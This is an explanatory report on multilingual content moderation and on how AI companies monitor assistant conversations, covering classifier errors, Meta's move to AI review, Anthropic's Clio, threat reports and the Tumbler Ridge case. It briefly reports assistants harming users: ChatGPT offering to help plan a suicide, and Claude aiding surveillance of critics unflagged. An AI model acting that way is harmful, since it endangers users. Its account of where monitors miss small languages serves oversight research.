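A program can recognise Thai from its alphabet alone, but it has more trouble with a ten-word post that mixes English with Tamil typed in Latin letters. In interviews for *Think Outside the Data*, practitioners said their tools for collecting posts often mistook such text for English. Other tools confused Tamil-English mixtures with Kannada-English or Telugu-English ones, because the three Indian languages share many roots. Some mistook Arabic for Persian or Urdu, which use similar scripts.

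An English classifier will recognize few of the words in a Tamil threat and will probably give the post a low score. If the post is flagged anyway, the wrong language label may send it to a reviewer who reads only English. The study found that, for this reason, companies often fail to match posts with suitable reviewers.

A label can also be correct but too broad. "Arabic" covers both Moroccan and Iraqi speech, and a classifier trained mostly on one will do worse on the other. When the software cannot process a language, it has to rely on user reports, pictures and any sounds it recognizes from other languages, according to Global Voices.

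### Translating the post, or not

A platform can translate posts into English and score the translation, or it can score the original with a classifier trained on many languages. Translation lets the company use its best classifier everywhere, but any translation error affects the score. Facebook's software translated a Burmese call for killings into a sentence about a rainbow, which contained nothing for a classifier to flag.

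Translation tools often work better on an old or foreign version of a language than on the one local people use. Kenyan researchers in the interview study said that Google Translate handled outdated forms of Sheng, a fast-changing mix of Swahili and English, better than current ones. Tanzanians found that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over their standard Swahili. Quechua specialists complained that companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which contain few of the insults people use online today.

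Even an accurate translation can fail to convey a threat. During Kenya's election violence of 2007–08, people used *madoadoa*, meaning "spots", to incite attacks. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, a phrase from a popular song that means "I am not told what to do". Both terms seem harmless when translated into English. A professor who works on Swahili said that researchers could not study how the coded language had changed because they had no access to the posts from either election.

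### Scoring it

A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Many systems first simplify the text, for example by cutting "beautiful" and "beautify" down to the same root. This works well in English, where a root has only a few forms, but a root in Tamil or Quechua can have thousands. A Tamil lecturer said software often cuts a word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, down to a word for sprout, and the classifier then ignores it.

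Newer models split words into fragments, mostly according to which letters often appear together. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of a verb, a future marker and an emphasis marker. Fragments split anywhere else are meaningless. A Quechua linguist reported that results improved significantly when the team used a tool that followed the grammar. So at least some of these problems have known solutions, but interviewees from industry said their companies preferred large general models to methods designed for a particular language.

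The labels are another weak point because they depend on who assigns them. A researcher working on Tamil said that some Indian users call Muslim women in burkas "shuttlecocks". Feminist activists and survivors of harassment helped the team label such insults. They also recognised "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern of harassment, while the gig workers companies usually hire, mostly men, would have marked it as harmless.

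A lack of local knowledge also produces false alarms. A Meta employee pointed out that Western news outlets mostly print "Allahu Akbar" in stories about terrorism, so a model trained on those stories will associate the phrase with violence, even though people say it every day in joy and grief.

Only four of the 22 interviewees worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, so most described tools available to outsiders.

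### How well classifiers do in eight languages

Tonneau and colleagues measured how often classifiers make errors. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 of the tweets from that September day, with three people judging each one. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's rules at the time. The researchers then ran several widely used classifiers on the tweets and kept the best one for each language.

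None of the detection systems tested could find most of the hate speech in any language without also flagging a great deal of harmless text. The most common false alarms were rude tweets that did not attack a protected group. The systems performed particularly poorly on non-European languages. They also did worse on English than on several other European languages, so having a lot of text in a language does not guarantee good results.

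The team also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without giving it any examples. It found a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. Stronger models have come out since, and a company could also give the model examples and the full text of its rules. But no model can score perfectly on this test, because the human labellers agreed only moderately about what counts as hate.

The study covered eight widely spoken languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Classifiers probably do worse in Amharic or Burmese, though the study did not test this.

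### What a small error rate does to the queue

Harmful posts are rare, which makes them difficult to pick out even with a fairly accurate classifier. Besides recall, the size of the queue depends on the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags by mistake. If *p* is the share of posts that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

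Suppose users write 10 million posts a day in each of two languages, and 0.1% of the posts are harmful. The classifier works fairly well in one language and badly in the other. In each language, reviewers can check 800 flagged posts a day, chosen at random from the queue. These numbers are invented.

| | Well-supported language | Poorly supported language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
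| Recall | 80% | 25% |
| Harmful posts flagged | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 44% | 5% |
| Harmful posts among the 800 checked | 356 | 38 |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, false alarms fill the review queue because there are 999 harmless posts for every harmful one. Reviewers for the poorly supported language work just as hard as the others but find about a ninth as many harmful posts. The company would need 66 times as many of these reviewers to check the whole queue, and they would still not see the 7,500 harmful posts that the classifier missed. For the other language, it would need 23 times as many reviewers, and the classifier would have missed 2,000 harmful posts.

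Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but lower recall further. The company also needs labelled posts in each language to know where to set the threshold. Earlier research cited in the interview study found that Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic language, underrated toxicity in Swahili and Hindi but scored similar English and German text more accurately. So a threshold that works in English would miss more abuse in Swahili.

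### Putting the worst posts first

Reviewers can find far more hateful posts by starting with the highest scores than by picking posts at random. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. For a language with 10 million posts a day, though, the top 3.2% is 320,000 posts, or 400 times as many as the reviewers in the example can check.

*HateDay* (2024), another study of a single day's tweets, estimated how many tweets a platform's reviewers would have to check to find hate speech. If they checked the 1% of tweets scored as most likely to be hateful, they would find 20–40% of the hate speech in most languages. To find more than 80%, they would have to check at least 10% of all tweets. In Turkish, checking 10% would find only 40%.

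Tonneau and colleagues also simulated a queue that puts hateful and popular tweets first. With the number of moderators platforms had reported, the queue would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result, partly because there are more posts and partly because the classifier ranks them less well. At the reported staffing levels, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated.

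The study concludes that the technology is good enough and that hate stays online because of how companies spend their money. The case is strong for German, where preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about $21 million a year, but weaker for all eight languages together, where the same reduction would cost 7.9% of Twitter's global revenue. The calculation also assumes the company can hire people who read each language.

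The tweets give more support to the study's conclusion. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. The researchers found no link between a tweet's language and its chance of removal, though they could have detected only large differences. Scams disappeared far more often than ordinary tweets. If Twitter was leaving most hate online even in languages where its software worked best, a better Arabic classifier alone would probably have changed little.

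### Reviewers who cannot read the post

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a harmful post when they see it. Bereket Tsegay, a former moderator at TikTok's hub in Kenya, spoke Amharic, but his queue contained videos in Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He judged videos by their pictures and the number of reports. TikTok told The Christian Science Monitor, which first reported his account, that it combines technology with human moderators in many languages, but declined to say which African languages its software covers. Global Voices retold the story in an article by a man who builds moderation software for African languages and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

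One industry practitioner in the interview study said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects the moderators did not understand. When a moderator guesses wrong, the company makes the wrong decision about the post and may then use that decision to train its next classifier.

If the reviewers in the poorly supported language recognised only half of the harmful posts they opened, they would catch 19 instead of 38. The company would see a queue full of posts its reviewers had marked harmless, and might reasonably conclude that the country was calm.

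### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

A company can also police one side of a conflict more heavily than the other without intending to. In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests, riots, rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. Meta later commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had studied Myanmar, to examine how the company had treated Arabic and Hebrew posts. Meta's final update (Meta, 2025) describes BSR's work as a rapid review, not a full human rights assessment.

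BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed some posts and missed harmful ones in both Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more posts in Arabic and had probably missed more harmful posts in Hebrew. Its software also flagged Arabic posts at a significantly higher rate before anyone reported them. BSR attributed much of the difference to Meta's rules, which reflect laws about designated foreign terrorist organisations, and to its having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

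BSR suggested two possible reasons for the errors in Arabic and asked Meta to investigate them. The classifiers may have been less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, and the system may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Cases rose as much as tenfold on the worst days, and staff told BSR there were too few reviewers in either language.

Each wrongful removal counted as a strike against the user, and the strike stayed in place unless the user appealed. Strikes could make an account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds, and Meta did not tell users when it lowered their posts. Meta penalized users more heavily when it wrongly found that they had praised a terrorist group than when it wrongly found incitement.

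Human error caused one of the most visible failures. A worker in Meta's outsourcing operation copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The block hid posts with the hashtag from search results. People were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days before. Someone reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained the cause the next day. People could discover the problem by searching for the hashtag, but users had no such way to tell that their posts had dropped down the feed.

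BSR could not say how far enforcement in either language was from the right level, because nobody had estimated the number of harmful posts in each country. Meta had no specific measure of the posts it missed, so the finding about Hebrew comes from interviews and internal documents. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and Hebrew is the main language of a rich country, so neither is an obvious case of neglect. Languages with fewer resources may have similar imbalances that no consultant has investigated.

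### When the removed post is evidence

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' ability to share their experiences as they happened, and that wrongful account strikes mattered most for activists and journalists. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, mistakenly disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics when it acted against groups linked to terrorist organisations. It restored the accounts once it learned of the error.

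Wrongly removing posts is unjust to users and also makes harm harder to detect. A witness's video of a killing can look much like the killers' own, and a person who quotes a threat to report it repeats its words. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers often confused quoting hate with expressing it. When a platform removes such posts, it and the public lose warnings from the people most likely to give them.

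The footage may also disappear from public view before investigators see it. In 2017 YouTube's software for finding extremist content took down thousands of videos that documented the war in Syria. A company can reduce the damage by keeping private copies for investigators, as Facebook did in Myanmar, but local reporters and human rights groups rarely have access to these copies.

A crude classifier in a violent country can therefore miss most of the threats and still remove many of the warnings.

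### Meta's move to language models

Large language models could avoid several of these problems. They can process a post in context without a separate classifier for each language, and their training data includes far more slang than an old dictionary does. Meta (2026) said in its March announcement that its new systems could add capacity in any language as needed.

Meta said in March that it would shift content review to AI carefully over the next few years. By June, AI was handling half of its review tasks, and the target was 90% by the end of 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same Financial Times reporting, says the target applied only to some types of content. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that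 Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, some of them on its integrity teams. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company is also cutting back on outside moderation firms such as Accenture.

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, on average, and found 10% more violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) adds that language models helped reduce the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This is probably a real improvement, but nudity looks much the same in every country. The other successes Meta has detailed involve scams, fake celebrity accounts, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts. Software can often catch these from clues such as a changed password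 or a suspiciously low price, and none of the examples involves incitement to violence.

Employees gave The Guardian a less favourable account in November, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams have lost half their staff. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed, which is a failure late in the detection chain.

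The employees gave no error rates, and seeing colleagues lose their jobs to these systems may affect their judgement. Other reports do confirm that serious mistakes happen. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions that autumn on the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, on a US protest coalition and on a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group counts only the cases it hears about, so some of the increase may be because more people know where to complain.

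These victims were also unusually well placed to complain, because a presidential campaign can call a newspaper and Meta will probably answer. Most users have only the appeals process, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI often handles the appeals too. But Meta says that people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account.

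Meta's way of testing new systems also gives reason to doubt that the improvement extends to every language. The company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers, and says it switches only if the system consistently does better. It cannot make this comparison in a language where it has no experienced reviewers. The Decoder reports that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions, which in some languages include many guesses.

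### What an average can hide

Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes could be correct even if mistakes doubled in every small language. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 950 in large languages and 50 in small ones, and the new system makes 870, which is 13% fewer. If 100 of those are in small languages, twice as many as before, the other 770 are in large languages, a drop of 19%.

Even if every language improved equally, the gain would be modest where monitoring is poor. Meta's comparison is with human reviewers, so its figures apply only roughly to the earlier example. If the classifier for the poorly supported language found 10% more harmful posts and raised 13% fewer false alarms, precision would rise from about 5% to 6%. Reviewers would find 48 harmful posts a day instead of 38, compared with 356 in the well-supported language before any improvement.

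Meta's other published measures are also averages. Its enforcement report puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of all content was removed wrongly. Both figures can be true because platforms remove only a small part of what people post. But users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so even a tiny share can be tens of millions of mistakes.

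To estimate precision, Meta has people check a sample of removed posts, and a third person settles disagreements. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the sample includes "multiple languages" and that the company is still working to expand coverage. It does not name the languages, and Meta has not listed the ones its new systems cover.

Precision does not measure how many harmful posts stay up, so Meta also estimates prevalence by having people label a sample of content. The estimate depends on whether those people recognise violations. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose when Meta changed its reviewer training in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to the training. If the labellers do not know a coded slur, prevalence will look low and the company will appear to be doing well. Meta has also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, so a slur that its models do not detect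 could be missing from both the removals and the prevalence estimate.

Publishing precision for each language would take fairly little work. Native speakers could estimate it to within about five percentage points by checking 400 randomly chosen removals, so a hundred languages would need 40,000 checks. Recall would take much more work. If one post in a thousand is harmful, the checkers would have to read about 400,000 random posts in a single language to find 400 harmful ones, although they could read fewer by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily and adjusting the estimate to account for this. Tonneau and colleagues, a team of ten, had 540,000 tweets labelled. Meta could do the same in the few languages where it has most reason to fear violence.

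## Monitoring private conversations with AI assistants

Outsiders cannot test a company's monitoring of its AI assistant the way Tonneau and colleagues tested Twitter's, because they cannot read the conversations. The company itself uses software for most of the reading and mostly finds what it has decided to look for.

### What the companies look for

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, much like the first stage of the pipeline for public posts. When OpenAI detects a user planning to hurt someone else, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. If users may hurt themselves, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 helpline in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and in other countries to a website that lists helplines.

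OpenAI and Anthropic also employ investigators, who follow suspicious accounts and look for others run by the same people. Their priorities limit what they find. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes users whom ChatGPT offered to help talk to spirits or plan a suicide. Some of them felt the effects for months. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child abuse material. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so the company did not see how common these exchanges were, even though its investigators could probably have understood the language.

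### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find uses and harms that nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read users' conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small Claude model reads each one and answers a question the analyst has chosen, such as what the user asked for. It answers in one or two English sentences and leaves out names, places and all other proper nouns. For the mother in the invented dosing case, it might write that the user asked how much fever medicine to give a young child.

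Another program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups the summaries using k-means, which picks a set of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Clio would probably group the mother's question with other questions about children's medicines, whatever language the parents wrote in.

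Next, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then writes a title and a short description. A final check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts see the remaining clusters as a map or a tree, with a few dozen broad headings divided into thousands of specific ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

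When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search engine spam this way, although no single conversation in the network broke the rules.

Clio can also show what the classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how worrying each conversation was, then looked for high-scoring clusters that the classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play. This method costs far less than paying people to read random conversations. But if the scoring model and the classifiers both misread Hausa, the comparison won't show what the classifiers miss in that language.

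### Accuracy in 15 languages

To test Clio, the researchers used nearly 19,500 conversations that Claude had made up, spread evenly over 15 languages and 20 harmless topics. They measured how often Clio put a conversation under the right topic, which random guessing would do 5% of the time. Accuracy was 95.4% in English, 94.1% in Hindi, 93.9% in Arabic, 93.7% in Afrikaans and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15. On a second made-up set, covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84% overall, and the researchers did not break that figure down by language.

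The gap between English and Georgian is small, but the test was easier than real use. Claude writes tidier Georgian than people type on their phones, and it presumably understands its own phrasing well. None of the 15 languages has as little digital text as Santali. Sorting conversations by topic is much easier than spotting mistakes in them. The test would count Clio as correct for filing a conversation under health even if the assistant had recommended three times the right dose for a child.

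These figures come from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. Anthropic planned to keep upgrading Clio to its latest models, so accuracy is probably higher now.

### How a small language disappears

Even a perfectly accurate system can miss harm in a language that few of an assistant's users write in. Suppose that 0.02% of the assistant's conversations are in one language, and that 2% of those contain the same dangerous advice. With these invented percentages, a sample of one million conversations would contain about four with that advice, and Clio discards clusters with fewer than 25 conversations.

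| | General sample | Sample from that language alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| In the language | 200 | 10,000 |
| With the dangerous advice | 4 | 200 |
| Large enough to keep | No | Yes |
| Cost of the run | $488 | $5 |

A general sample would need 6.25 million conversations to contain 25 with the dangerous advice (25 ÷ (0.0002 × 0.02)), and would cost about $3,050. It would need twice as many conversations if the minimum were 50, the example *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives in its description of Clio. Separately sampling 10,000 conversations in the language costs $5, if the company can identify the language and has that many. If the language accounts for 0.02% of conversations, the company needs 50 million in total to have 10,000 in that language, which is not many for a popular assistant.

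Even without a minimum cluster size, which Anthropic removes in its safety work, the four conversations might still go unnoticed. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, and because the summaries are in English, these four would probably join thousands of others under a title like "advise parents on children's medicines". The usual summary also records only what the user asked for, not whether the answer was right. Clio records the language, but it is instructed to write "Arabic" rather than name the dialect, and it does not support analysis by geography.

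A company would therefore have to change the question as well as the sample, for example by asking whether the assistant recommended a dose and whether the dose was safe. Clio allows this. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio on only those. It could do the same for an election in Kenya, or for every conversation in Hausa, though it would need someone who could judge the results.

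On its Alignment Blog, OpenAI describes models that look for bad behaviour by the assistant across millions of conversations in multiple languages. The models explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and estimate the effect on the user. Users appeared unable to notice some of the faults the models found. This kind of review could help the mother in the invented case, who has no idea that the dose is wrong. But the reviewing model would still have to know that one word covers several sizes of spoon, and it may well make the same mistake as the assistant.

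Judging each conversation separately removes the need for a cluster, but false alarms become a problem again. Suppose the reviewing model catches every dangerous answer and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. In the general sample, the four dangerous answers would be mixed in with about 5,000 false alarms. The sample drawn only from the language would produce 200 dangerous answers and 49 false alarms, which one native speaker could check in a couple of days.

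### What the threat reports show

Both companies publish reports on the hostile users they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, most of which worked largely in languages other than English, and explains how Anthropic found each one. The report rates their reach on a scale from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6.

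| Operation | Main audience | First lead | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign | Central African Republic | Outside: the research project All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Six continents | Inside | 2 |
| Commercial election platform | Malaysia | Inside | 2 |
| Russian state-media writers | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and others | Inside | Not rated |
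| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iran and abroad | Inside | 3 |
| Fake news favouring the Awami League | Rural Bangladesh | Inside | 3 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Inside | 2 |
| Posts posing as grassroots opinion | Kenya | Outside: OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN bodies and social media users | Inside | 3 |

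Anthropic found seven of the nine operations itself, a much better record than Facebook's in Myanmar. Outside tips led it to the other two, which were the only ones aimed at a single African country. That would happen by chance one time in 36, but it is weak evidence because no one set out to test for the pattern. One of the two had the widest reach of any operation that Anthropic rated. Its material aired daily on a radio station in Bangui, and people who knew the station and its Russian backers could investigate it without seeing any prompts.

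The Bangladeshi case suggests that language is no longer the main barrier to finding this kind of abuse. One person in Gaibandha District used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali. Anthropic does not say how it detected the operation, but some clues required no knowledge of Bangladeshi politics. The program that generated the stories was called "fake_news_3.py" and requested them in identical batches.

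OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar admissions from a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In isolated cases they told it what they did for a living. One gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

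People tell an assistant things they would never post publicly, so the company may see an operation while its organisers are still planning it. But someone who sincerely believes a false rumour and asks for help wording it reveals no such plan. The company also can't track the material once it leaves the conversation. OpenAI could not verify how much money the scammers took, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the Bengali videos.

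The same few countries of origin come up repeatedly in OpenAI's reports. Of the ten cases in the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), four probably came from China, and others came from Cambodia and the Philippines or had possible links to Russia and Iran. The October edition (2025) covers another scam network apparently in Cambodia. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers Chinese accounts, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers Russian ones. Much abuse comes from these countries, but investigators also have more reason to look there.

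These reports list successes, so readers cannot tell from them what share of operations the companies catch. Anthropic admits to some lapses, including a case linked to Chinese state security in which Claude helped with surveillance of critics over many sessions without triggering any safeguard. The reports are also about users who mean harm. The mother asking about fever syrup has done nothing suspicious, so an investigator would have no reason to open her account.

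### The people who read flagged conversations

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

Even a small shortage of reviewers soon causes long delays. Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 800. After 30 days, 6,000 conversations are waiting. If the team reads them in order, a threat made on day 30 to kill someone that weekend will go unread for more than a week. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would help with the clearest threats. But classifiers tend to give lower scores to threats in poorly supported languages, so those conversations might never be read.

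OpenAI pays other people to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve the company's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) indicates the scale. If both accounts are right, OpenAI has many more people reading conversations to improve ChatGPT than to find users in danger. A contractor who knows Indonesian might notice a dangerous answer, but that would help only if the contractor had a way to report it.

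### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). On 10 February 2026, the teenager killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police said she also injured about 25 people.

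To meet OpenAI's threshold for reporting to the police, the account had to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to the website Seekyoursounds, OpenAI says it avoids reporting too readily because a police visit can itself be distressing. This reason has some merit, since hundreds of millions of users will describe many violent fantasies to an assistant but very few real plans. But requiring imminent risk will exclude most people who are months away from acting.

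The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police announced her name.

OpenAI already had a meeting with provincial officials scheduled for the day after the shooting. The provincial government says the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter at the meeting, and asked for the RCMP's contact details the next day. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police have since confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack. The request for contact details suggests that OpenAI had no established contact with the national police of Canada, a rich, largely English-speaking country that borders the United States, though the company may only have wanted to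 reach the right investigators.

The early steps of the detection chain worked about eight months before the attack. The software flagged the account, staff considered what to do about it, and someone had the authority to act. The failure came in the choice of response, when OpenAI decided in June not to report the account to the police. A better contact would not have changed that outcome, and no one can know whether a warning would have prevented the killings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reports that the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

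All of this would have been harder in a country where the deployer had no staff. A reviewer would have had to judge from a translation whether the user was serious, work out which police force was responsible, and find someone there who would answer.

### Conversations the developer never sees

None of these methods works on conversations the company has no record of. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer then receives no record of the conversations. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the finished system, which ran on local models. The Chinese police-linked operations in OpenAI's February report also used locally deployed models.

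Conversations through business customers' products are a less obvious gap in monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues left them out of their published results. Anthropic does run Clio for safety work on some traffic from companies that build products on Claude, but it excludes certain trusted organisations whose agreements bar it from retaining their data. If a hospital chain with such an agreement offers a chatbot under its own name, the chain may hold the only copy of a dangerous answer. It probably has staff who speak the patients' language, which the developer lacks, but the chain decides whether any of them read the conversations.

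### When the authorities are the danger

Monitoring and reporting more conversations could help detect harm, but in some countries it would put users at risk. Mali's security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, according to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, both of which Anthropic cites. Anthropic also found a municipal cyber police unit in China using Claude to track government critics, and units linked to Iran's security agencies using it to build tools for identifying people online. A company that referred worrying conversations to the local authorities in these countries might be sending them to these same agencies.

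Even without referrals, monitoring creates records that a government can demand or a hacker can steal. Clio's privacy measures reduce this risk. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the originals, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. Some risk remains, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from the output of systems like Clio.

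Users of small languages are hard to monitor because there are few of them, which also makes their privacy the hardest to protect. Anthropic's privacy scale accepts a description that could narrow a user's identity to a few thousand people. If an assistant has only 2,000 users in some language, naming the language already narrows it that far, and adding "asked about leaving the country" could narrow it to a handful. A minimum cluster size that hides four dangerous answers about fever syrup would also protect four people planning to flee, by hiding their conversations.

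The risk depends largely on what the company is looking for. It has to know which account to ban, and sometimes who is behind it, to catch a hostile user. But a dangerous dosing answer can be caught from the question and the assistant's reply alone, so the company can remove the account details before anyone reads them. Anthropic could sample 10,000 conversations in one language this way without learning anyone's name. It would need to find the accounts again only to warn the parents, which software could do with a message in the app.

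## Reports from users and trusted flaggers

A post that the software misses can still reach a reviewer if someone reports it. User reports matter more on Facebook and Instagram than they used to. Since January 2025, Meta has waited for them before acting on less severe violations, according to its *Human rights report*, published in August 2026.

### Ordinary user reports

Where a company has no staff, the reporting form is often an obstacle, as it was in Myanmar when Facebook offered it only in English. People may also be afraid to use it. Facebook does not reveal who reported a post, but a soldier who searches a villager's phone at a checkpoint might find the company's reply to the report.

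Reporting harm can be difficult even in languages the company supports. In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram required unnecessary steps to report illegal content. It called some of the designs "confusing and dissuading" (quoted in Hutchinson, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*, 2026). According to *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool, and some messages suggested consulting a lawyer first. If, hypothetically, 5% of users gave up at each click, 57% would get through 11 clicks and 36% would get through 20.

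The menus also steered people towards reporting a breach of the platform's own rules, which creates fewer legal duties for the company than a report of illegal content. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes this problem, drawing on research by the non-profit HateAid.

Meta has now agreed to bring the tool within two clicks. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* says that the commitments are legally binding and that Meta has four months from 30 November 2026 to carry them out. Three days later the Commission made another preliminary finding, that Meta had given users inadequate tools for reporting scam advertisements (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The commitments cover only users in the EU, so Meta has no obligation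 to offer the shorter form in Kenya, though doing so would probably cost little more than translating it.

A large number of reports can be as misleading as a small one. Suppose 5,000 supporters of a governing party report a journalist's video, and 12 villagers report a threat to burn down their homes. A queue sorted by the number of reports would put the video ahead of the threat. A company can give more weight to users whose past reports turned out to be right, but its reviewers decide which reports were right, and if they cannot read the language, many of their decisions are guesses.

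In a December 2025 letter titled *Meta*, the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders asked Meta what it does to stop people from silencing activists by filing false reports in bulk. Her office later noted that Meta had not replied.

### How a priority channel works

A company can choose a few organisations in advance and read their reports first, instead of judging thousands of unknown reporters. Meta calls its version the Trusted Partner program. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). Internews is a non-profit that supports independent media around the world and has been a partner since at least 2018.

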